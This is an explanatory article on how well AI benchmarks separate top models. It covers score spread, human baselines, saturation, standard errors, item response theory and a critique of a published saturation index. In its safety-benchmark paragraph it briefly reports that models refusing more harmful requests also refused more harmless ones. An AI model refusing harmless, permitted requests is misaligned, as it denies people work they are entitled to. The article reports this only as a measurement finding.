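# Benchmark discriminative power: how well a test separates the best AI models, and what a gap to human scores shows

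## Two readings of a benchmark score: spread between models and distance from people

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items that a model gets right. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same items, but *HumanVQA* (2026) counts only 49 that give one among 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Where a human baseline exists, a model's score can be compared with people's scores as well as with other models', and a benchmark can be good for one of these comparisons but useless for the other.

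The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a simple example of a benchmark. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and "Some men are playing a sport", the right answer is that the second follows. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) had five crowdworkers, including the one who wrote the pair, label each test pair, and a label needed three votes to become the official answer. The test has 10,000 pairs, so a percentage point of accuracy is about 100 of them. The best model they tried scored 78.2%. A single worker's label matched the official answer 89.0% of the time, which is the closest SNLI has to a human baseline.

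In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) use "task" for a skill and "benchmark" for one concrete sample of it. For example, multiple-choice reading comprehension is a task, and the Cosmos benchmark tests it on passages of English personal narrative. Bowman and Dahl know of no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully, but researchers can only run concrete benchmarks.

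Benchmarks give researchers a common goal and a way to compare models on equal terms, according to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists deployment, investment, marketing and policy among the decisions that scores now shape. A buyer who pays extra for the higher-scoring of two models, or a regulator who sets stricter rules for it, is assuming that the difference in score reflects a difference in ability. But part of any score is noise, meaning variation caused by something other than ability, such as which items the test's makers happened to draw. A benchmark has discriminative power to the extent that it shows real differences between models above that noise.

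### Three invented tests

The score spread is how far apart the scores of a stated group of models are on one benchmark. The human gap is the human baseline minus a model's score. The table gives both for three made-up tests of 500 items each, all taken by the same five models.

| | Scores of the five models | People | Score spread | Human gap of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 90, 90, 91, 91, 92% | 95% | 2 points | 3 points |
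| Test B | 20, 35, 50, 60, 70% | 72% | 50 points | 2 points |
| Test C | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3% | 100% | 1 point | 97 points |

Tests A and B have almost the same human gap, but the spread on Test B is 25 times as wide. Tests A and C have almost the same spread, but the best model is 3 points behind people on one and 97 points behind on the other. Knowing either the human gap or the spread is therefore not enough to work out the other.

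Only Test B gives a usable ranking. Its two closest models are 10 points apart, or 50 items, and luck rarely produces a difference that large on a test this long. On Test A the best and worst models are only 10 items apart, and the five could well rank in a different order on another 500 items of the same kind. On Test C all the models are within 5 items of each other. If Test A had 50,000 items, the same 2-point gap between its best and worst models would be 1,000 items, which luck would be very unlikely to produce.

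The spread also depends on which models are included. Adding an old model that scores 40% to Test A widens the spread to 52 points, but the test is no better at telling the leaders apart. For someone choosing among frontier models, the strongest available at the time, only the spread among those models matters.

Real tests can also differ much more in their gap to human scores than in their spread between models. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with the same task but ten kinds of text in place of photo captions. They trained and tested the same three model designs on each corpus. The scores were 80.6, 81.5 and 86.7% on SNLI, and 64.8, 66.9 and 72.3% on MultiNLI items from the genres used in training. Individual annotators agreed with the official answers at nearly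 the same rate on both, 89.0 and 88.7%. The best model's gap to human agreement was therefore about seven times as large on MultiNLI, at about 16 points instead of 2, while the spread between models grew only from 6.1 points to 7.5. Three models are a small sample, and two of these were simple baselines.

### Saturation, stagnation and headroom

Tests A and C both fail to rank the five models, but they differ in headroom, the room left for a better model to score higher. Test C has 97 points of headroom, while Test A has at most 8, and perhaps fewer.

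Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test allows. They also measure saturation with a numerical index based on the top five scores. A benchmark is stagnated if the top models' scores are indistinguishable but well below the maximum. Test A is saturated, Test C is stagnated, and Test B is neither. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, started out much like Test C. Stagnation can come from a weakness that all current models share, from noise, from a test too coarse to show the differences, or from faulty items. It can end when a new kind of model arrives.

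The ceiling complicates the definition because it need not be 100%. Bowman and Dahl point out that crowdworkers produced most language benchmarks under limited quality control, so there is no reason to expect that a perfect score is achievable. Some official answers are wrong, and others are matters of opinion. Bowman and Dahl's example of a disputed answer is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would answer no, but some regulators have argued yes. If 5% of the items in Test A have wrong or disputed answers, the real ceiling is around 95% and the best model has about 3 points left to gain. If every answer is sound, it has 8 points left, which weakens the case for calling the test saturated.

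Since nobody knows the true ceiling of a real test, Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in, and they concede that saturation is often hard to distinguish from stagnation. The stand-in alone can't distinguish Test A from Test C, because the leaders on both tests are at the best score any model has reached. The human baseline helps because people score 100% on Test C. Every item therefore has an answer that somebody can find, so unanswerable items can't explain the models' low scores.

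### Passing the human score

Researchers sometimes treat the human baseline as the approximate upper limit of a test. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured people on a set of language tasks to learn how much headroom remained. Bowman and Dahl argue that once models have beaten a serious estimate of human performance, there is little reason to expect much more room for improvement.

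Akhtar and colleagues disagree with that as a general rule, and Test B shows why. Suppose a sixth model scores 80%, which is 8 points above people and 10 above the next-best model. The test still ranks models as well as before, because people's 72% is not the highest score the items allow.

SNLI partly supports this. In *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, the Stanford NLP Group lists a 2018 OpenAI model at 89.9%, already above the 89.0% of a single annotator, and a 2021 model at 93.1%. The difference between the two models is about 320 test pairs, far more than chance would produce. The test therefore continued to separate models for at least three years after they passed the human figure.

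It is less clear what the extra points measured. Bowman and Dahl note that a model can learn from the training data how annotators usually vote, whereas each annotator reports a personal judgement. On items where reasonable people disagree, the model can then beat any one person at guessing the majority answer without understanding the sentences any better. So the later SNLI scores probably reflect real differences between models, but partly in how well they predict annotators' votes.

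Saturation can be good news. Suppose the items in Test A ask a model to read the due date off a scanned invoice, and 5% of the scans are too blurred for anyone to read. Five models that score 90 to 92% have nearly mastered the task. The test can't rank them because they differ little in skill, and a buyer can choose on price. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, expects a similar pattern more widely, with cost, speed and reliability mattering more as benchmark scores converge.

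High, tightly packed scores don't prove mastery, though. Models that have mastered a task should do as well on new items from it, and the language models of the late 2010s often did not. Kiela and colleagues describe systems that beat the human score on a benchmark and then failed simple examples of the skill it was supposed to test. The best model in the MultiNLI comparison is a milder case. It came close to people at judging sentences about photographs but fell well short on letters, travel guides and telephone calls. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes a further risk in continuing to use a nearly saturated test, which is that the remaining gains come increasingly from tuning to that test's quirks and don't carry over to other data.

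### Tests that models overtook

The usual response has been to build a harder test. Williams and colleagues made MultiNLI in 2017 because the best models were within a few points of people on SNLI, which left little room for fine comparisons between strong models. A year later, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) averaged scores on MultiNLI and eight other language tasks. The best average was 70.0 at launch and 83.9 by late May 2019. Nangia and Bowman estimated the human average at 87.1, using non-experts who learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples. By early July, a model had reached 88.4.

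The replacement, SuperGLUE, was already out. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, in *SuperGLUE* (2019), collected about 30 proposed tasks and kept eight, dropping, among others, those too easy for BERT, the model behind most of the recent progress. Their strongest baseline averaged 71.5 against 89.8 for people, and they expected the gaps to be hard to close. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that about nineteen months later, on 29 December 2020, a Microsoft model averaged 89.9, one tenth of a point above the human figure. The model was ahead of people on three of the eight tasks and behind on the other five. For example, it scored 76.4 against 80.0 on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Older tests had lasted longer. *Dynatask* (2022) estimates that the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of ImageNet took several years to saturate, while GLUE and SuperGLUE took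 about one.

The same is happening with the tests that came after SuperGLUE. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 the best models reached or approached the human baseline on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), MMMU (university-level questions with images) and AIME (competition mathematics). On Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts, frontier models gained 30 points in one year.

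In about two years, MMLU-Pro went from spreading models apart to scoring many of the best ones almost the same. It appeared in 2024 as a harder version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and offered ten answer options per question. Two OpenAI models that were 1 point apart on MMLU were 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, the top fifteen models scored between 87.0 and 91.2%. Eight of them scored between 87.0 and 87.4%, a difference of at most about 50 questions out of more than 12,000.

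## Statistical theory: how small a difference a test can detect

The eight models that scored within 0.4 points of each other on MMLU-Pro might finish in a different order on another 12,000 questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how likely that is by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. A model has a true accuracy on the whole pool, and its benchmark score estimates that accuracy, just as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates an election result.

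### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model would answer a share s of the pool correctly. On one randomly chosen item it scores 1 with probability s and 0 with probability 1 − s. The variance of that item score, meaning its average squared distance from s, is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s², which simplifies to s(1 − s). If the n items in a benchmark are independent, their variances add up to ns(1 − s). Accuracy is the total divided by n, so its variance is that sum divided by n², or s(1 − s)/n. The square root of this is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between a model's score and its true accuracy:

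SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

Nobody knows s, so researchers put in the observed score instead.

The best and worst models on Test A, the first of the invented tests above, scored 92% and 90% on 500 items. Their standard errors are 1.21 and 1.34 points. The difference between two independent scores is noisier than either score, because the variances add:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here the standard error is 1.81 points, so the two-point lead is about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would finish at least that far apart more than a quarter of the time. Researchers conventionally require a lead of at least 1.96 standard errors, which equally good models would produce only 5% of the time. The table gives the smallest lead that meets this threshold on tests of different lengths.

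| Number of items | Lead needed when both models score near 50% | Lead needed when both score near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 12,000 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |

Halving the noise takes four times as many items. By this standard, the eight MMLU-Pro models are tied, but the leader, at 91.2%, is clearly ahead of all eight.

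The gap that chance produces between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of models. If five models all had a true accuracy of 91% and each took its own set of 500 items, the best and worst scores would differ by about 3 points on average.

The formula is also unreliable on short tests. A model that gets 30 items out of 30 right has a standard error of √(1 × 0/30), which is zero, even though it could still make mistakes on other items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends other methods for them.

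### Comparing models item by item

The calculation so far applies to two models that took different tests. Benchmarks normally give every model the same items, which removes some of the luck from the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an exam example. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier, but that can't explain the gap if both took the same exam.

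Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the lead. Only the disagreements matter. Say the leader wins W₁ of them and the other model wins W₂. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin flip that moved the lead up or down by one item, with a variance of 1. The lead W₁ − W₂ would then have a standard error of √(W₁ + W₂), so its size in standard errors is:

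z = (W₁ − W₂)/√(W₁ + W₂)

If one model scores 92% on a 500-item test and another scores 90%, the leader has 10 more correct answers. If the models disagree on only 10 items and the leader wins them all, z is 10/√10, or about 3.2, and chance would give one model all 10 only once in 512 tries. If they disagree on 50 items and split them 30 to 20, z is 10/√50, or about 1.4, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. Both cases produce the same two scores, so the scores alone can't show which one applies.

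If the two models' mistakes were independent, the models would disagree on about 82 items, with one right on 46 and the other on 36. That gives z = 1.1, the same as the calculation for separate tests. Comparing item by item helps to the extent that models get the same items wrong.

Two models usually miss many of the same items, but the overlap is not enough to make a two-point lead on 500 items convincing. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on one item is close to s(1 − s), about half of what unrelated mistakes would give. With that variance, the two models would disagree on about 41 items of Test A, and the lead would be 1.6 standard errors. The 10-to-0 split is more plausible for two versions of the same model than for rivals from different companies.

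Readers who see only total scores can't count the disagreements, so Wang asks leaderboard operators to publish results for each question, as several already do.

Miller also works out how many items a test needs. Suppose researchers want to detect a true lead of δ at least 80% of the time, while wrongly declaring a difference between equal models only 5% of the time. The lead must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives:

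n = 2.80² × V/δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one item. With V = 1/9 and a lead of 3 points, n is 969, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items. The number of items needed depends heavily on V. Miller gets 1/9 by assuming that item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions give 1/12 and about 730 items. For a pair like the one on Test A, with V at about 0.08 and a lead of 2 points, the formula gives about 1,600 items.

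### Item response theory

Accuracy gives every item the same weight. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, instead describes each item separately. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, use a version in which the probability p that a model answers an item correctly is:

p = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability, one number that applies to every item.
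- β (beta) is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a chance halfway between γ and 1.
- α (alpha) is item discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability.
- γ (gamma) is the guessing rate, the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right. Blind guessing among four options makes it 0.25.

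When a model's ability is far above an item's difficulty, the exponential term is close to zero and p is close to 1. When its ability is far below the difficulty, p is close to γ.

Suppose an item can't be answered correctly by guessing, and two models have abilities half a unit above and half a unit below its difficulty. If α is 1, their chances of getting it right are 62% and 38%. If α is 3, the chances are 82% and 18%, so the same difference in ability is much easier to detect.

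Researchers estimate these numbers from a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. They look for the abilities and item properties that make the grid most probable. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by convention.

### Why even odds are the most informative

A useful item is one where a small change in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success, compared with the randomness of a single answer. With no guessing, the slope of the curve is αp(1 − p) and the variance of one answer is p(1 − p). Statisticians square the slope and divide by the variance to get the item's Fisher information:

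I = α²p(1 − p)

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to choose items that suit each model. An item gives the most information when its difficulty equals the model's ability, so that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With α = 1, the information is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the model has a 99% chance, it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items at 50% therefore give a standard error of about 0.2 units. At 99%, the same precision takes about 2,500 items.

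Scores near 90% are less noisy than scores near 50%, as the earlier table showed, but differences between models shrink even faster than the noise as scores approach 100%. Suppose two models differ by 0.2 units of ability on 500 identical items with α = 1. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger is expected to score about 55%, a lead of 1.6 standard errors. If the weaker model scores 99%, the expected lead is only 0.2 percentage points, or 0.3 standard errors.

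The formula is symmetrical, so an item that a model has a 1% chance of passing is as uninformative as one it has a 99% chance of passing. A benchmark can therefore fail to rank models because it is too hard, like Test C, or too easy, like Test A.

An item that every model passes, or that every model fails, adds the same amount to every score and so can't change the ranking. As Vania and colleagues point out, unanimous results also put no constraint on α, so the item's discrimination can't be estimated. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) removed such items before fitting their model to eight safety benchmarks. An item that every current model fails may still become useful when a stronger model arrives, provided the item has a sound answer.

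How informative a test is depends on how many items each model has a real chance of both passing and failing. An average score near 50% doesn't guarantee that there are many such items. If all the models pass the same 250 of 500 items and fail the rest, every model scores 50% and the test can't rank them, even though there is plenty of headroom.

The most informative items also change as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model's training and calculated how informative each item of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, would be at 50 points along the way. Very easy items were the most informative at the start of training, and very difficult ones were at the end.

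### How guessing shrinks differences

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, or 0.25 + 0.75k, so guessing reduces every difference in knowledge by a quarter. Two models that know 50% and 60% of the answers are expected to score 62.5% and 70%, which turns a 10-point difference into 7.5 points. The gap between models and people shrinks in the same way if people guess too.

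Guessing reduces the noise much less than it reduces the difference between those two models' scores, so on 500 items the lead falls from 3.2 standard errors to 2.5. Subtracting the guessing floor and rescaling the scores restores the 10-point difference, but it increases the noise by the same factor, so the lead stays at 2.5 standard errors.

With ten options, blind guessing shrinks differences between models by only a tenth. If nothing else changed, a 1-point gap on MMLU, which has four options, would grow to about 1.2 points with the ten options of MMLU-Pro. The two OpenAI models were 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, so most of the increase must have come from something else, such as harder questions or more tempting wrong answers.

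Guessing also changes which items are most useful. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for information that accounts for guessing. With α = 1 and γ = 0.25, the maximum falls from 0.25 to about 0.15, and it occurs where a model has a 68% chance of success instead of 50%. The loss is proportionally larger on hard items. For a model two units below an item's difficulty, information falls from 0.105 to 0.028, because many of its right answers are lucky guesses. Hard multiple-choice questions are therefore a poor way to compare weak models.

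Models can sometimes rule out some options before guessing. A model that rules out two of four has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, which is one reason to estimate γ from the data.

### Correlated items

The standard error formula assumes that each item is drawn independently from the pool, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same material. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model without allowing for this, and 1.34 points when allowing for it. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

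Translated questions cause the same problem. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Researchers can correct for this by treating each passage or problem as the unit of sampling, but only if they know which items belong together.

### Variation from run to run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. When a model answers each item once, the formula s(1 − s)/n already includes this randomness. But it doesn't show how much of the noise comes from the items and how much from the run. Wang separates the two:

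total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which items the test happens to contain, and prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same item. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction variance.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools) and two randomness settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement on these tasks takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

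Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not make the scores repeatable. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then searched a single file in one run and failed, but searched a whole folder in the other and solved the problem. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. One model's average score with the simpler harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

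Variation between runs can be concentrated in some items. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five identical runs of one mid-range model on 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time and failed one every time, and its results on the other 16 varied.

Repeating a test can let it detect much smaller differences between models. In an example by Miller with 198 items, the same number as in GPQA Diamond, collecting ten answers per item instead of one cuts the smallest lead the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers can't remove the uncertainty that comes from which 198 items were drawn. For the same reason, Wang warns against using the spread between runs as the only error bar. A model could give the same answers every time and still lead only because the questions happened to suit it.

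The wording of the prompt and the choice of program that extracts or grades the answers can also change the score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Abilities that do not lie on one line

The IRT formula gives each model a single ability, but models can have different strengths. Suppose one model gets 95% of coding questions and 85% of law questions right, and another gets 85% and 95%. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 90%. If 70% of the questions are about coding, the first model leads by 92% to 88%. Adding more questions in the same proportions would make that lead look more certain, even though it comes entirely from the mix of questions.

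How far real models depart from a single line depends on which tests researchers include. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes several distinct skills among 60 models on 44 tasks. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that such a dominant factor may largely reflect model size. If so, the factor shows that larger models tend to do better on most tests, but not that the tests measure a single skill.

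The safety benchmarks are a clearer case. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so those that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on another, and no single ranking can describe both.

IRT estimates also require many test-takers, and there are far fewer language models than students. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the discrimination of one benchmark's items separately on two halves of their models, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half had only 28% as much in the other. Adding assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Discrimination may also depend on an item's wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same MGSM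 problems in different languages, and the average rank correlation between their discrimination estimates was only about 0.1.

A single ability may still be a good enough approximation within one benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues found that fitting one ability to each benchmark separately worked better than using models with several abilities or fitting a single ability across all six of their benchmarks.

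## Surveys of public leaderboards: how many tests still separate the best models

You need to know which questions each model got right to count the questions on which two models disagree, or to estimate how well a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Public leaderboards mostly list only total scores, so a survey of many benchmarks has to judge each one from a few totals and the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues did this for 60 text benchmarks and concluded that 29 no longer separate the top models well, though that count depends heavily on how they measured saturation.

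### How they chose the 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five of these documents and had public documentation, a clear scoring rule and a reasonably current leaderboard with several models. They added two more from a search of 186 highly cited papers, then filled gaps so that they could compare different kinds of test, such as English-only and multilingual ones.

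The final set runs from GLUE and SuperGLUE to Humanity's Last Exam, with benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, who wrote it and whether its answers are public. A second person reviewed every entry.

Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample consists of popular benchmarks. A test that has appeared in five company reports is usually not new, and developers have had reason to improve their models' scores on it. So the share of saturated tests among all published benchmarks could be quite different.

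### The saturation index

The index uses the best score on the leaderboard, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of items, n:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n^0.5)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of a difference between two scores, but with n replaced by its square root. R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by SE. S is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when S is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high beyond that.

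Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%. The formula treats the 400 items as if there were only 20, so the standard error is 9.0 points, R is 0.22 and S is about 0.95, which is very high saturation. If the formula used all 400 items, the standard error would be 2.0 points, R would be 0.99 and S would be about 0.38, which is moderate saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the actual number, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and almost no measured saturation. This is a practical choice, not an estimate of how noisy the scores are. Some discount is fair, since questions about the same passage don't give independent evidence. But for DROP, a reading test among the 60 benchmarks, the square root makes 9,622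 questions count as 98 independent ones, while Miller's correction makes them count as about 1,000.

The paper's cut-offs also conflict with each other. Akhtar and colleagues say that the top models are statistically similar when R is at most 1.96, the usual 95% rule. An R of 1.96 gives an S of about 0.02, so by that rule the top models are indistinguishable on every benchmark with an S of 0.02 or more. But their count of 29 includes only benchmarks with an S of at least 0.7, which requires an R below 0.6. The paper therefore labels a benchmark with an S of 0.1 "low saturation" even though its top models are statistically similar by the paper's own rule.

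The table shows the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. The last column recalculates R with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | R with n^0.5 | S and its label | R with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.30 | 0.92, very high | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99, very high | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.51 | 0.77, high | 2.9 |
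| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.78 | 0.55, moderate | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 1.23 | 0.22, low | 8.7 |

With the square root, R is below 1.96 on all five, so under the 95% rule the leaders would be indistinguishable even on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap is 285 questions. Akhtar and colleagues instead say that benchmark keeps strong discriminative power, which fits the last column much better than it fits their own R. They also write that the gap on TruthfulQA exceeds the uncertainty, but the gap is 6.7 points and their standard error is 8.6.

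Switching to the true n would not by itself fix the index, because the labels would then be wrong in the other direction. The 1.96 rule is meant for two models picked in advance, while the first and fifth models on a leaderboard are picked for being far apart. If five models were equally good and each took its own set of items, the best and worst would differ by an R of about 1.6 on average. That gives an S of only 0.07, so the index would show low saturation even though the models had identical ability. Chance would produce an R above about 2.7 only 5% of the time, and LiveCodeBench is just above that threshold at 2.9.

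The inflated noise and the strict cut-off partly cancel out. On a 400-item test with scores near 91%, S is at least 0.7 whenever the first and fifth models are less than 5.4 points apart. Five equally good models would differ by more than 5.5 points by chance only 5% of the time, so the label is about right. On a test with 12,000 items and scores near 90%, such as MMLU-Pro, any gap below 2.4 points counts as high saturation, but chance rarely produces a gap above 1.1. The index therefore tends to exaggerate saturation on large tests. Real chance gaps are smaller still, because models on a leaderboard answer the same items, which removes some of the luck.

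S also doesn't account for how high the scores are. For the invented tests from the start, S is 0.95 on Test A, where the models score 90 to 92%, and 0.96 on Test C, where they score 2 to 3%. LiveBench, a real benchmark, has the highest S of the five examples, but its leaders score about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest that it has stagnated. The 29 benchmarks therefore include both tests that models have nearly mastered and tests on which they are stuck at similar, lower scores.

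### Which benchmarks were saturated

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9. The models listed in the examples, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, were released in 2025, so the count doesn't cover the current generation.

The ranking of benchmarks by S is more reliable than the labels. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root with the true n, the new ranking correlated at 0.92 with the old one, but only 18% of benchmarks kept the same label. Ignoring test size altogether left 23% with the same label, and using the top three models instead of the top five left 48%. They say that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring band, but MATH-500 moved further, from very high saturation to low. It seems safe to say that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, but the same data could support several counts besides "29 of 60".

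Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. S was at least 0.7 for 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The trend is not statistically significant. With 60 benchmarks in three age groups, or about 20 per group, a difference of 12 percentage points amounts to two or three benchmarks. Since more than 40% of the youngest group reached that level, a recent release date is a poor guarantee that a test still separates models. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench scored high on the index even though both add new questions over time.

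Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts S from all the recorded properties at once. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors, and older tests and smaller tests were more saturated. The number of citations mattered little once they accounted for age.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the first and fifth models score 92% and 90%, S is 0.95 on a test with 400 items and 0.61 on a test with 40,000. A longer test measures differences more precisely, but this result can't show that the top models' scores are further apart on longer tests. The statistical model accounts for 88% of the variation in S, an unusually close fit for 60 benchmarks and many predictors. Some of that fit probably arises because test size is both a predictor and part of the formula for S, and some may not carry over to other benchmarks.

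### Safeguards that made no visible difference

Several features that designers rely on showed no detectable benefit. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, and benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Tests whose questions follow a fixed template did not differ significantly in saturation from those with varied wording. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old against 49.

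Akhtar and colleagues' conference slides present the private-test result under the heading "Myth Busting", but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to call the benefit of private tests a myth. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because with 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated overall, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The study shows that keeping a test private doesn't guarantee that it will stay unsaturated for long, but it could easily have missed a real benefit.

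Private questions are also meant to stop models from scoring well by recalling answers they saw in training. A test could succeed at this and still saturate because every leading model has learned the skill.

Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, even at similar ages. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard as examples of tests that stayed unsaturated for a long time. Age still complicates the comparison because the crowdsourced tests were older on average, and experts may also write harder questions. Models can eventually score well even on hard tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reports that a model had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, by August 2026.

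Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data, were more saturated than those without. They were also 21 months older on average, so people have had longer to find their faults. Akhtar and colleagues don't claim to know which causes which.

These comparisons all depend on leaderboards, many of which are incomplete. Some benchmarks have several leaderboards that use different prompts or grading programs. Many leaderboards also stop adding new models, which is hard to avoid because developers lose interest in a test once it stops showing a difference between models. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain looked for scores from four leading models and found none for MMLU or MATH-500. A survey of those two benchmarks would have to rely on older or weaker models.

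### Standard deviation among models of the same period

A simpler measure uses every model from a given period instead of only the first and the fifth. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines a benchmark's discriminability at a given date as the standard deviation of the scores of all models released within a fixed time of that date. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score is from the group's average. When it approaches zero, the benchmark is saturated.

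For the invented tests, the standard deviation is 0.8 points on Test A, 20 on Test B and 0.5 on Test C. This matches the earlier conclusion that only Test B gives a usable ranking. The standard deviation is in percentage points, involves no cut-offs, and doesn't depend on a single pair of models.

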